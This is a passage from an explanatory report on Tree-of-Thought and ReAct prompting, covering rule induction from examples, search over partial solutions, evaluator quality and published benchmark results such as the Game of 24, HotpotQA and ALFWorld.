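# Tree-of-Thought and ReAct prompting, and whether guided reasoning helps language models infer rules

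## Inferring a rule from examples, and the ways to prompt for it

Tree of Thoughts and ReAct are two methods for guiding how a large language model reasons towards an answer. Tree of Thoughts (2023) organises the model's intermediate reasoning as a search over partial solutions. ReAct (2022) alternates written reasoning with actions and their results. Both build on chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its steps before it answers. Chain-of-thought prompting had raised scores on arithmetic word problems and other tasks with several steps.

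Rule inference, or induction, means working out a general rule from examples. It is less clear that written reasoning helps here. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *The Curse of CoT* that written reasoning lowered accuracy on a broad set of induction tasks, while *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) reports a moderate improvement on a different set.

### Finding a rule and applying one

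One small puzzle, a case study in Zheng and colleagues, shows what the task involves. Each list on the left turns into the list on the right:

- [81, 18, 0, 41, 0, 89] gives [41, 0, 89]
- [43, 47, 41, 83, 0, 22] gives [22]
- [20, 89, 0, 53, 73] gives [53, 73]

The rule is "everything after the first 0", so [18, 91, 89, 21, 0, 53, 40, 93] gives [53, 40, 93]. Applying the rule only requires finding the 0 and copying what follows, but someone who has just the three pairs must think of the rule first, and nothing in the pairs singles out the 0.

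Most well-known tests of language models measure deduction, the application of a known rule. A mathematics problem comes with its axioms already fixed, and a programming problem with its syntax, as *InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) points out. *MatheMagic* (2025) compares deduction with inferring a rule from examples by posing the same altered arithmetic either with the rule in words or with examples alone. Most models given only the rule beat a model given only 512 examples. The models behaved differently when every example followed a different alteration, so they were evidently responding to the consistent rule but failing to identify it, rather than taking the odd-looking sums for mistakes and falling back on ordinary arithmetic. *Learning Representations for Reasoning* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 could follow most of the list rules that the stronger GPT-4 had discovered,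 which also suggests that the difficulty lies in discovering a rule.

### Why the examples never settle the matter

Demonstrations, the input-output pairs shown in the prompt, help by ruling out wrong rules. The puzzle's second and third pairs fit both the true rule and "everything after the last 0", but the first pair has two 0s and fits only the true rule of the two. "Everything after the first multiple of 10" fails on the third pair, which contains 20. But "everything after the first number below 10" fits all three pairs and also gives the right answer to the test question. It would take an input such as [50, 7, 0, 31] to distinguish it from the true rule, which would return [31] instead of [0, 31].

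Other rules that fit every demonstration get the test question wrong. One example is "everything after the first 0 if the list has at most six numbers, and otherwise the whole list reversed", which fails because the test input has eight numbers. Anything could replace the reversal, so there are infinitely many such rules. More generally, Chan and Cotterell (2026) state in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* that any finite set of examples is consistent with infinitely many programs that give different outputs on unseen inputs.

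A learner therefore has to bring something of its own. In Chan and Cotterell's treatment this is a prior, a probability p⁰(f) for each program f before any examples arrive. The examples D then strike out every program that gets one of them wrong, and the survivors keep their relative weights:

p(f | D) ∝ p⁰(f) if f reproduces every pair in D, and 0 otherwise.

The absurd rule about long lists stays in the running for ever on this account. It just starts with very little weight.

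People have such leanings too, and the order in which they see the evidence affects which rule they infer. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which players see members of an unknown set of numbers. After 30, 31 and 33, they settle on something like "numbers around 30", and they tend to keep that rule even when 24, 21, 36 and 39 suggest multiples of 3. If the 31 comes late, they settle on multiples of 3 and ignore the 31.

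Another way to make a rule identifiable from examples is to narrow the class of possible rules. Hua and colleagues use string-rewriting rules in which what happens to a letter depends only on a short stretch of neighbouring text. In the simplest class, where a rule depends on windows of k input letters, the outputs for all strings of up to k letters are enough to identify the rule. For a two-letter alphabet and k = 3, this takes 15 input-output pairs, counting the empty string. If the rule is "change b to a after ba", only one of the 15 pairs shows a change (bab becomes baa), but the full set still identifies the rule.

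Most benchmarks offer no such guarantee. An answer counts as wrong if it departs from the rule the designer had in mind, and the designer assumes that solvers will also prefer simple rules. The score therefore always partly measures how well the model's leanings match the designer's.

### The task in symbols

In-context learning means doing a new task from demonstrations in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights (the internal numbers that training sets). Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, made the method widely known with GPT-3, typically using 10 to 100 demonstrations per prompt. They left open whether a model learns such a task from the prompt or recognises one it learned in training.

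This report uses Zheng and colleagues' definition of the task. The model receives k demonstrations, D = {(x₁, y₁), …, (x_k, y_k)}, and a single rule f, which a person could put into words, produces every output, so yᵢ = f(xᵢ). Given a new input x, the model must predict y = f(x). In the list puzzle, k is 3.

With direct answering the model gives y at once, with no written reasoning before it. The probability of a given answer is

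p(y | x, D).

With chain-of-thought the model first writes a rationale, the text of its reasoning, and then answers. The probability of producing that rationale and that answer is

p(rationale | x, D) × p(y | rationale, x, D).

In the second factor, the model's answer depends on the rationale, but x and D are still in the prompt, so the model can also draw on the examples directly. The formula doesn't require the answer to follow from the reasoning. A bad rationale may make the answer worse, or the model may give an answer that doesn't match its rationale.

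"Chain-of-thought" covers two set-ups. In the original, from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), each demonstration contains worked reasoning between the question and the answer. Wei and colleagues wrote eight such examples by hand for most of their arithmetic tests. The second set-up, which *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) also describes, just adds an instruction like "Let's think step by step". Zheng and colleagues use an instruction and keep the demonstrations free of reasoning. This is the natural choice for rule inference, since a worked solution to one of the demonstrations would more or less give the rule away. But it means that the models they test don't get the worked reasoning that produced Wei and colleagues' gains.

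A reasoning model is trained to write long reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are early examples, and in some later models the user can switch this "thinking mode" on or off. Such a model can propose a rule, detect that it fails and try another within one reply. Zheng and colleagues kept reasoning models out of their main comparison because the ones they had could not answer directly.

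### What a study can score

Most studies score the model's next output, which is easy to check but is weak evidence that the model has the rule. In the case study, Llama-3.1-405B gave exactly the right list, [53, 40, 93], but did not have the rule, at least not in any form it could write down. It stated that the function keeps numbers that come immediately after a larger number, with a special provision for 0s. The Python function it wrote for this rule returns [89, 21, 53, 40] on the test input, and on the first demonstration it returns [18, 41, 89] instead of the correct [41, 0, 89].

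Researchers can instead ask the model to state the rule itself. One prompt in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the model the transcript of a game with unknown rules and asks it to state the rule concisely, without using "perhaps". Such statements take more work to mark. The experimenter can run a rule written as a program on the data, but a rule written as a sentence needs a judge. Zheng and colleagues used another language model as the judge, and its verdicts matched human ones about 97% of the time.

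Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, scored both the outputs and the stated rules on 480 grid puzzles, classifying the rules by hand. In one puzzle the intended rule is to return the colour in the middle of the row. Claude Sonnet 4 proposed finding the values that occur least often, sorting them and returning the second smallest, which fits the demonstrations and happens to give the correct output. When the grids were presented as text, about 27% of the correct outputs from OpenAI's o3 came with unintended or wrong rules, against about 7% for people. The human figure is less certain because roughly a fifth of the people's rules were impossible to classify. When the grids were presented as images, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%. Output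 scores can therefore overstate or understate how well a model infers rules, depending on the format.

A study can also let the learner choose its own examples and score whether it finds the rule. In Chan and Cotterell's setting, the learner picks an input, an oracle supplies the output, and the learner tries to identify the program in few questions. Piriyakulkij and colleagues model the game Zendo, where players spend seven rounds building arrangements of coloured shapes and learning whether each one obeys a hidden rule, and then classify eight new arrangements. These tasks require the learner to choose informative examples, a skill that the other two scores don't measure. In the list puzzle, someone deciding between "after the first 0" and "after the first number below 10" could tell them apart by asking about [50, 7, 0, 31], but not by asking about another list of large numbers with one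 0 in it. A learner might be good at fitting rules to the examples it receives and still waste its questions on uninformative lists.

### The main families of tasks

Studies in this area often use the same few datasets. The last column gives the number of demonstrations per question in Zheng and colleagues' experiments, which also included SALT, a translation task similar to MiniSCAN.

| Task family | What the model sees and must produce | Demonstrations |
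|---|---|---|
| ARC, MiniARC, 1D-ARC | Coloured grids before and after a transformation, usually written as numbers; the model transforms a new grid | 2 to 10 |
| List Functions | Lists of numbers before and after an operation, as in the puzzle above | 3 |
| SCAN | Commands in English and the action sequences they stand for | 5 to 8 |
| MiniSCAN | Strings of invented words, some of which translate into other words while others mean an operation such as "repeat three times" | 14 |
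| COGS | English sentences and formal representations of their meaning | 10 |
| RAVEN | Rows of symbols that follow a pattern, with one symbol missing | 2 |

A benchmark's name does not determine its difficulty. List Functions has 250 tasks, which range from simple operations on single digits to rules like "list each element as many times as its tens digit". Zheng and colleagues use three demonstrations, while *Heuristic Classification of Thoughts Prompting (HCoT)* (2026) uses eight. *Learning Representations for Reasoning* uses sixteen pairs for training, half of them for checking candidate rules. It also reports two kinds of accuracy, one per test pair and a stricter one that counts a task as solved only if every test pair is correct. These differences make List Functions scores hard to compare across papers.

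### Full frameworks and single prompts

Guidance here means instructions that tell a model how to reason, not information about the task. Tree of Thoughts and ReAct can provide it in two forms that are easy to confuse.

The full Tree of Thoughts and ReAct frameworks both need a component outside the model. In Tree of Thoughts, an external control algorithm calls the model repeatedly with different prompts and backtracks when a line of reasoning is exhausted (*Agentic Large Language Models, a survey*, 2025). In ReAct, the extra component is an environment. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (*ReAct*, 2022) distinguish thoughts from actions. A thought only adds to the text the model is working from, while an action makes the environment return an observation, such as a few sentences from Wikipedia.

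A single-prompt version asks the model to write as if all this were happening. The best-known one for Tree of Thoughts, from *Using Tree-of-Thought Prompting to boost ChatGPT's reasoning* (Hulbert, 2023), tells the model to imagine three experts who each write down one step, share it and move on, and who leave if they realise they are wrong. Hulbert acknowledged that the published systems relied on multiple calls to a model and that the framework had more components than the prompt.

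Zheng and colleagues used Hulbert's prompt for Tree of Thoughts. For ReAct, they used a template with the headings Thought, Action and Observation, which the model fills in within one reply. They chose single prompts to keep the comparison with plain chain-of-thought fair. That is reasonable, but it changes what the results are about. Suppose a model working on the list puzzle writes the faulty Python function above and decides to test it on the first demonstration. In a full ReAct system with a Python interpreter, the observation would be [18, 41, 89], which would prove the rule wrong. In the single-prompt version, the model writes the observation itself and may well write [41, 0, 89].

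## Tree of Thoughts: searching over partial solutions

With chain-of-thought, a model that takes a wrong first step usually keeps building on it, because it writes from left to right and the step stays in its text. In Tree of Thoughts, an outside program keeps several partial solutions, has the model judge how promising each one is, and drops the worst. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) took the idea from Newell, Shaw and Simon, who from the 1950s onwards described problem solving as a search through a tree of partial solutions. Each node of the tree is a state s = [x, z₁, …, zᵢ], which consists of the problem x and the thoughts z written so far.

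### The four choices

Tree of Thoughts is a template, so anyone who applies it to a new task has to decide what counts as a thought, how to generate candidates, how to score them and which search algorithm to use.

A thought is one step of the solution. In the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to make 24, it is one line of arithmetic. In a crossword it is the answer to one clue, and in a writing task it can be a plan for the whole passage. Yao and colleagues advise making thoughts small enough that the model can produce several good, varied ones, but big enough that it can judge whether they are likely to lead to a solution. A single token (a word or piece of a word) is usually too small to judge.

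The program can generate candidates for the next thought in two ways. It can run the same prompt several times and collect independent samples, which works well when the options can vary widely, as with paragraph-long plans. When the options are short and few, independent samples tend to repeat each other, so the program prompts the model once for a list of proposals.

The evaluator is the same model with a different prompt. It can rate each state, for example with a number from 1 to 10 or a label of "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", by trying a few steps ahead and using common sense (1, 2 and 3 are too small to reach 24). It can also compare all the states and vote for the best, which suits qualities like coherence that are hard to score in isolation. The scores only need to be roughly right, and the program can run the evaluator several times and pool the results.

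Yao and colleagues tried two search methods. Breadth-first search moves down the tree one level at a time and keeps the b best states at each level. Depth-first search follows the most promising state until it reaches an answer or the score falls to a set threshold. It then backtracks to the parent state and tries the next option. Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, finds a similar division in later work, which uses systematic best-first search for shallow tasks and depth-first or other lookahead methods for deep ones.

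The breadth-first version fits in a few lines:

```
ToT-BFS(problem x, proposals per state k, steps T, breadth b)
    S ← {x}
    for t = 1 to T:
        C ← all states [s, z], for each s in S
              and each of the k thoughts z the model generates from s
        score every state in C with the evaluator
        S ← the b states in C with the highest scores
    return the answer the model writes from the best state in S
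```

This version never returns to a state it has dropped. Its only protection against a misjudgement is to keep more than one state.

### One game, worked through

For this game, Yao and colleagues set T = 3 and b = 5, and the evaluator labels each candidate three times. The table illustrates how the first round might go with the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13; it is not a record of a real run.

| Proposed first step | Numbers left | Label | Outcome |
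|---|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | sure | kept |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | sure | kept |
| 13 − 10 = 3 | 3, 4, 9 | maybe | kept |
| 9 − 4 = 5 | 5, 10, 13 | maybe | kept |
| 10 + 13 = 23 | 4, 9, 23 | maybe | kept |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | impossible | pruned |
| 9 × 10 = 90 | 4, 13, 90 | impossible | pruned |

The first state gets "sure" because a quick look ahead finds 4 × (10 − 4) = 24. Of the three "maybe" states, only 3, 4, 9 can reach 24, by 4 × (9 − 3). The other two are dead ends, but their numbers are a reasonable size and a few quick tries won't rule them out.

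In the second round the program expands all five states. From 4, 4, 10 the model might propose 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6 ("sure"). It might also propose 4 + 4 = 8, which leaves 8 and 10 ("impossible", since no operation on them gives 24). Dead ends are now easy to spot, because every step from 5, 10, 13 leaves a pair that cannot make 24. The third round produces 4 × 6 = 24, and in a last call the model writes the steps as one expression, (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24.

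With b = 1, the program would have kept only one state after the first round. If the evaluator had wrongly ranked 5, 10, 13 highest, the program would have lost the game at that point.

### The original results

Yao and colleagues ran GPT-4 in May 2023 on 100 fairly hard games, numbers 901 to 1,000 in a list of 1,362 sorted by how long people take to solve them.

| Method | Games solved |
|---|---|
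| Direct answering | 7.3% |
| Chain-of-thought | 4.0% |
| Most common answer among 100 chains | 9.0% |
| Direct answer, then up to 10 corrections with feedback on whether it was right | 27% |
| Best of 100 direct answers | 33% |
| Best of 100 chains | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, b = 1 | 45% |
| Tree of Thoughts, b = 5 | 74% |

The well-known comparison of 4% with 74% is between a single chain of about 67 tokens and a search that generated about 5,500. The best of 100 chains is a fairer comparison because it used about 6,700 tokens per game. Picking the best chain requires a way to identify the right answer, but a calculator can do that here. The tree's success rate was 25 percentage points higher for a similar number of tokens, though it cost more ($0.74 per game against $0.47). About 60% of the chains had already failed after their first step, which fits the explanation that early mistakes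 are the problem.

In the crossword task, the model had to fill 5 × 5 grids using depth-first search with a limit of 100 steps. It got 60% of words right, against 15.6% with chain-of-thought, and completed 4 of the 20 puzzles. Without backtracking, the share of correct words fell to 20%. Turning off pruning lowered the share to 41.5%, but the search reached the full solution of three puzzles it could not solve with pruning on. GPT-4 did not recognise some rare words, such as "agend", so the evaluator rated correct partial grids as impossible.

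The advantage in creative writing was smaller. The model had to write four coherent paragraphs ending in four given sentences, and GPT-4 scored the results out of 10. The tree averaged 7.56, chain-of-thought 6.93 and direct answering 6.19. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs, some of the authors preferred the tree's passage in 41 and the chain-of-thought passage in 21. But asking the model to keep improving a direct answer, without a tree, reached 7.67. GPT-4 had little room to improve on ordinary benchmarks. The tree raised its score from 86% to 90% on 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and from 82% to 83% on 100 questions from StrategyQA, which depend more on knowledge.

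### Long's variant, with a separate checker

*Large Language Model Guided Tree-of-Thought* (Long, 2023) describes a system with the same name that divides the work differently. The model only proposes the next step. A checker tests whether the partial solution breaks any rules, a memory stores the earlier states, a controller decides when to backtrack, and a prompter writes the next request to the model. Long suggested that the controller and prompter could be trained networks, but the version in the experiments used fixed rules. It backtracked whenever the checker rejected a state or the search had already tried more than five continuations from it.

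Long tested this on small Sudoku-like grids, in which every row and column must contain each digit once. With GPT-3.5 and at most 100 rounds of conversation, the system solved all 10 puzzles of size 3 × 3, 9 of 10 of size 4 × 4 and 8 of 10 of size 5 × 5. Prompting with worked examples solved about half of the larger puzzles.

A rule-based checker doesn't make the mistakes that GPT-4 made with rare crossword words, but it recognises only violations. A grid can obey every rule so far and still be impossible to complete, and Long attributed the failure on the 4 × 4 set to the checker's inability to detect such grids. It is also unclear how much the language model contributed, because Long did not run the same checker and controller with random guesses in place of the model's proposals. Random guesses might have done quite well on grids this small.

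### Generator or evaluator?

Tree of Thoughts can fail because the model never proposes a good step or because the evaluator rejects one. Yao and colleagues ran a quick test of which matters more by mixing two models in the Game of 24. GPT-4 in both roles solved 74% of games, and GPT-3.5 in both roles solved 19%. GPT-4 proposing with GPT-3.5 evaluating solved 64%, but the reverse solved only 31%, so proposal quality seemed to be the bottleneck.

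In *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied this more systematically by replacing one of the two components with an artificial one of known accuracy. For instance, they set the probability that an artificial generator would propose a step that could still lead to a solution. They also ran Tree of Thoughts with only real models, which gave the results below. "Knights and Knaves" is a logic puzzle about who is lying, here with three characters. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, and they used the 2B model as an evaluator only in the Game of 24.

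| Task and generator | Direct | Chain-of-thought | Tree, 2B evaluator | Tree, 8B evaluator | Tree, 70B evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24, 8B | 2.3% | 1.6% | 0.2% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| Game of 24, 70B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 10.8% | 33.4% | 33.8% |
| Knights and Knaves, 8B | 17.6% | 17.7% | – | 20.5% | 21.3% |
| Knights and Knaves, 70B | 39.9% | 40.4% | – | 52.0% | 52.0% |

In the Game of 24, tree search tripled the large generator's score but did not help the small one. Moving from an 8B to a 70B evaluator made almost no difference. Chen and colleagues conclude that the generator matters more than the evaluator and recommend pairing a large generator with a small evaluator.

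I think evaluation still matters, given Chen and colleagues' own results. With the 2B evaluator, the large generator's score fell from 33% to 11%, about what it got from a single chain. In the experiments with artificial evaluators, success rose with the evaluator's accuracy for every generator they tried. The table shows only that the 70B model was hardly better than the 8B model at judging steps. Chen and colleagues also cite an earlier study of a single generator, CodeLlama-13B, which found that tree search needed an evaluator at least 90% accurate to beat ranking finished answers.

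### When does splitting up a problem help?

Kang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Empirical Complexity of Reasoning and Planning in LLMs*, ask why steps should help in the first place, and when a chain of steps is not enough. Their starting point is a standard result from learning theory. For a predictor h that takes |h| bits to describe, trained on m examples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

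expected error ≤ training error + √((|h| + ln(2/δ)) / 2m).

So a predictor with a shorter description needs fewer examples. Suppose a word problem has four quantities, each with ten possible values. A lookup table that goes straight to the answer needs 10⁴ = 10,000 entries, but if every step combines only two quantities, each step needs a table of just 100. This is why a chain helps, at least if the model learns somewhat like a lookup table, which Kang and colleagues admit is a simplification.

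A chain also has to choose the right next step. This was easy in 49 of the 50 GSM8K problems they examined, because there was always an equation with only one unknown left. A tree should add little when the next step is easy to choose, and in their experiments it did about as well as a single chain. With the same number of tokens, the tree did worse than self-consistency, which samples many chains and takes the most common answer.

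The Game of 24 has no known quick rule for choosing the next step. Kang and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model on 1,200 worked solutions, and it still failed every test game, with or without written steps. Tree search did much better with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and better still when the model chose two numbers before choosing an operation.

Tree of Thoughts can do worse than direct answering when its thoughts are badly designed. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking coloured blocks, the plain tree did worse because the model kept proposing illegal moves. When the model had to state why a move was legal before proposing it (the hand is holding this block, and nothing is on top of that one), the tree performed best of all the methods.

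They also had the model write out the whole search itself in a task about finding flight routes between cities. In the full version, a program ran the breadth-first search and asked the model only which cities had direct flights. In the other version, the model wrote out every step in one chain, including the queue of cities still to visit. GPT-3.5 did about equally well both ways. GPT-4 did noticeably worse when it had to write out the search, particularly without examples. A single reply can therefore sometimes replace a search run by a program, but here the prompt spelled out an algorithm, which the "three experts" prompt does not.

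### Does outside search still help?

Reasoning models may not need an outside program to run the search, because they can correct themselves within one reply. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) distinguishes three ways of using extra computation: on one long chain of reasoning, which reasoning models do on their own; on many finished answers; or on partial solutions, as in Tree of Thoughts.

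The early reasoning models did not make search obsolete. In *Large Language Models in Numberland* (2025), OpenAI's o1 solved 73% of an easier set of Game of 24 puzzles but only 27% of a harder set. It rarely made arithmetic errors; more often, it failed to find a solution and answered that none existed. Three other reasoning models from early 2025 did not do much better on the harder set, and some reasoned in seemingly endless loops. The puzzles differ from those Yao and colleagues used, and the models are now well behind the best.

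More computation outside the model can still help a reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that taking the most common of many answers raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics exam, from 79.8% to 86.7%. The paper suggests that tree search could also complement long reasoning, but this improvement came from voting over finished answers.

Branching in the middle of an answer has a poorer record. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) tested beam search, which extends a fixed number of partial answers in parallel, on eight models. As the beam widened, accuracy on AIME and on graduate-level science questions stayed flat or fell, and for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B it dropped sharply beyond a width of two. However, beam search kept the text that the model assigned the highest probability, while Tree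 of Thoughts keeps the states that an evaluator rates most promising. The result therefore suggests caution about branching without a good evaluator, but it is little evidence about Tree of Thoughts itself.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth*, used an evaluator. With Qwen3-14B, they averaged accuracy over two years of AIME, a coding benchmark and a set of logic puzzles. Picking the best of 16 complete answers scored 38.8% and used 36,000 tokens per problem. Beam search scored 40.7% with 48,000 tokens. Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search, which keeps returning to whichever branches have scored well so far, scored 41.2%, only 0.5 points more than beam search, and used more than twice as many tokens (115,000).

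They blame the tree's exponential growth. With three options at each of 16 steps, there are about 43 million possible paths, so the search uses up its budget near the root and the model must finish the answer in one unchecked run. Their own method limits how many states each level can hold and, once a level is full, only expands states at that depth or deeper. With eight states per level and 16 finished answers, its basic form generates at most 8 × 16 + 16 = 144 states. The full method scored 45.7% with 30,000 tokens. Backtracking evidently mattered, because 59 of the 60 successful attempts on AIME 2024 returned to an earlier branch at least once, and ten of them first reached a wrong final answer.

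These results have two caveats. The same model had its thinking mode off when it wrote solutions and on when it evaluated them. The token counts also exclude the evaluator's output, which makes any method that calls the evaluator at every step look more efficient than it is. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls for a standard way of reporting computation, partly to make such comparisons possible.

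The evaluator also mattered more than the choice of search. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a separately trained evaluator, and their method beat the best of 16 answers by 8 points (62.4% against 54.3%). When Llama evaluated its own steps, their method's score fell 17 points to 45.1%.

Theoretical work supports the same conclusion. In *Caterpillar of Thoughts*, Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari (2026) treat generation as a random walk from which a program can return to any earlier state. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and each step has an even chance of falling into a permanent dead end. A single run has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success, but a program that can retry each step until it succeeds needs only 20 steps on average. They prove that an optimal strategy can keep a single best state instead of a widely branching tree. It generates a continuation from that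 state and moves on only if the continuation is closer to the goal. In the Game of 24, a version of this strategy solved 81% of puzzles with 15,300 tokens, while Tree of Thoughts solved 74% with 19,200, counting prompts. The 81% takes the better of two runs.

However, the proof assumes that the program knows exactly how far each state is from the goal. Azarmehr and colleagues show that random errors in these estimates are tolerable, but even small errors can ruin the search if they fall in the worst places. An evaluator that consistently misjudges one kind of step, as GPT-4 did with rare words, is closer to this worst case than to random error.

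On this evidence, outside search still helps a model that answers without long reasoning, if the evaluator is good. None of these experiments tests an evaluator-guided tree with a model that has its thinking mode on, so whether the tree would help such a model is unknown.

### What a tree would need to infer a rule

None of the original tasks requires inferring a rule. Players of the Game of 24 know the target and the permitted operations, and the rules of Sudoku and crosswords are also known. In creative writing, the prompt states what the passage must contain. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), which deals with a later version of the ARC grid puzzles, connects Tree of Thoughts to solvers that branch over several hypotheses instead of committing to one early. In such a solver, a thought could be a complete candidate rule or one decision about what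 the rule is like.

For the list puzzle whose rule is "everything after the first 0", the second option would work as follows. The model might first propose "the output always has the same length", which the demonstrations rule out because their outputs have three, one and two numbers. Another first thought, "the output is the end of the input", fits all three. The model would then extend that thought. "It starts at a fixed position" fails because the output starts at the fourth number in one pair and the sixth in another, but "it starts after some marker" still fits. At the next level, the model would specify the marker, and both "the first 0" and "the first number below 10" would fit the demonstrations.

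A program could evaluate complete rules by running them on the demonstrations. Early thoughts are harder to evaluate this way. A program can check whether the output is the end of the input, but "it starts after some marker" is too vague to run. The model would have to judge whether that thought could lead to a correct rule, much as it judges whether 5, 10 and 13 can make 24 in the Game of 24.

The stopping condition also differs. Any expression that uses the four numbers and equals 24 is correct, so the search can stop when it finds one. A search for a rule cannot stop at the first rule that fits every demonstration, because the two surviving markers would get the same score. To choose between them, the evaluator would also need a prior over rules or a new demonstration.

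Generating candidates would also be harder. Kang and colleagues count at most 36 first steps in the Game of 24 (six pairs of numbers with six operations each), so a program could list them all. No such list exists for first ideas about a rule. If the model never proposes a marker, even a perfect evaluator cannot find the right branch.

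## ReAct: alternating reasoning with actions

ReAct's actions, such as searching Wikipedia, can give a model new facts, while the search in Tree of Thoughts can only reorganise what the model already knows. Shunyu Yao led the ReAct paper and, the following year, the work on Tree of Thoughts.

### Thoughts as another kind of output

ReAct starts from an agent, here a language model that acts in some environment over several steps. At step t, the agent's context contains everything that has happened so far,

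c_t = (o₁, a₁, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t),

where each o is an observation and each a is an action. The agent chooses its next action using a policy π(a_t | c_t), which gives a probability for each possible action. Normally a_t comes from a set A of commands that the environment accepts, such as "open fridge 1". Yao and colleagues widened this set to

Â = A ∪ L,

where L is the space of language, so any text at all is allowed. A piece of text from L is a thought, which only joins the context:

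c_{t+1} = (c_t, â_t).

A thought can therefore help only by improving what the model writes later.

Because L is unlimited, an agent would struggle to learn useful thoughts from scratch. Yao and colleagues therefore used Google's PaLM-540B, a language model that could already write sensible text, and left its weights unchanged for the main experiments. The prompt contained one to six demonstrations of a person solving a similar task, with their thoughts typed alongside their actions. In the question-answering demonstrations, the thoughts and actions alternated. The household tasks could take more than 50 steps, so their demonstrations had only occasional thoughts, and the model decided when to write one.

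### One trace, step by step

For factual questions, the model had three actions. "Search" returns the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, or five similar titles if the page does not exist. "Lookup" finds a given phrase on the page and returns the next sentence that contains it, and "finish" submits an answer. Yao and colleagues deliberately kept this search tool weak so that the model would have to reason about what to look for.

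In one of the ReAct paper's demonstrations, the task is to find the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny extends into. The table contains a paraphrase of the demonstration.

| Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| Find the area the eastern sector reaches, then its elevation | search[Colorado orogeny] | A period of mountain building in and around Colorado |
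| This doesn't mention the eastern sector | lookup[eastern sector] | It extends into the High Plains |
| Now find the elevation of the High Plains | search[High Plains] | The name can mean either of two regions |
| The American one is needed | search[High Plains (United States)] | They rise from about 1,800 to 7,000 ft |
| That is the answer | finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft] | – |

In its first thought, the model makes a plan, but the plan cannot include a search for the High Plains because that name first appears in the second observation. In its fourth thought, the model responds to a search that returned the wrong kind of page. With chain-of-thought, the model would have to supply these facts from memory.

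The model can also use thoughts to keep track of its progress. In one household game, PaLM had to put a clean knife on a countertop. With ReAct, it found a knife, wrote that it had to go to the sink and clean it, and did so. When the demonstrations contained no thoughts, it picked up the knife and tried to clean it without going to the sink. The game returned "Nothing happens", and the model kept returning to the same few countertops and repeating commands that had already failed.

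### The original results

Yao and colleagues used two factual benchmarks. HotpotQA questions require combining information from several Wikipedia passages, and FEVER involves marking claims as supported, refuted or impossible to settle. They made the baselines by deleting parts of the ReAct demonstrations. They removed the thoughts to make the actions-only version, called Act, and removed the actions and observations to make the chain-of-thought version.

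| Method | HotpotQA (exact match) | FEVER (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 28.7% | 57.1% |
| Chain-of-thought | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Most common answer among 21 chains | 33.4% | 60.4% |
| Actions only | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| ReAct | 27.4% | 60.9% |
| ReAct, then 21 chains if it found no answer | 35.1% | 62.0% |
| 21 chains, then ReAct if no answer had a majority | 34.2% | 64.6% |

ReAct did better than chain-of-thought prompting on FEVER but slightly worse on HotpotQA, where it also scored below direct answering. Combining ReAct with voting over several chains of thought gave the best prompting results on both. All of these scores were far below those of systems trained for the tasks, which reached 67.5% on HotpotQA and 89.5% on FEVER.

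Yao and colleagues read 50 correct and 50 incorrect attempts by each method to find out why the two had such similar scores on HotpotQA. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures with chain-of-thought and none of the failures with ReAct. But ReAct had more reasoning errors (47% of failures against 16%), often because the model repeated the same thought and action in a loop. Another 23% of ReAct's failures followed a search that returned nothing useful. The remaining failures with both methods were answers that were right but worded differently from the official answer.

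Even with access to real observations, the model sometimes made things up. Asked whether the board game San Marco or About Time came out first, it searched for San Marco and found a district of Venice, then searched for About Time and found nothing. It then wrote that About Time is a 2013 film and concluded that San Marco was older. The answer was correct, but the model had supplied the key fact itself, and that fact was about a film rather than a game. Such cases made up 6% of the correct ReAct answers in the sample, compared with 14% for chain-of-thought.

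ReAct's advantage was clearer in tasks that require acting. ALFWorld is a text game with six types of household task, such as heating an apple and putting it in the bin. The best of six ReAct prompts succeeded in 71% of 134 games, and the six averaged 57%. The best actions-only prompt succeeded in 45%, and BUTLER, an agent trained on about 100,000 expert examples for each type of task, in 37%. In WebShop, where an agent must buy a product that matches a description, ReAct succeeded on 40.0% of 500 requests and the actions-only prompt on 30.1%. Human experts reached 59.6%.

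The kind of thought also seemed to matter. Yao and colleagues tested a version of ReAct whose thoughts could only restate the current goal and the next thing to do. With its best prompt, this version reached 53% on ALFWorld. In the knife game, it wrote that it needed "a clean knife", then picked up a dirty one and put it on the countertop without cleaning it.

### Which part does the work?

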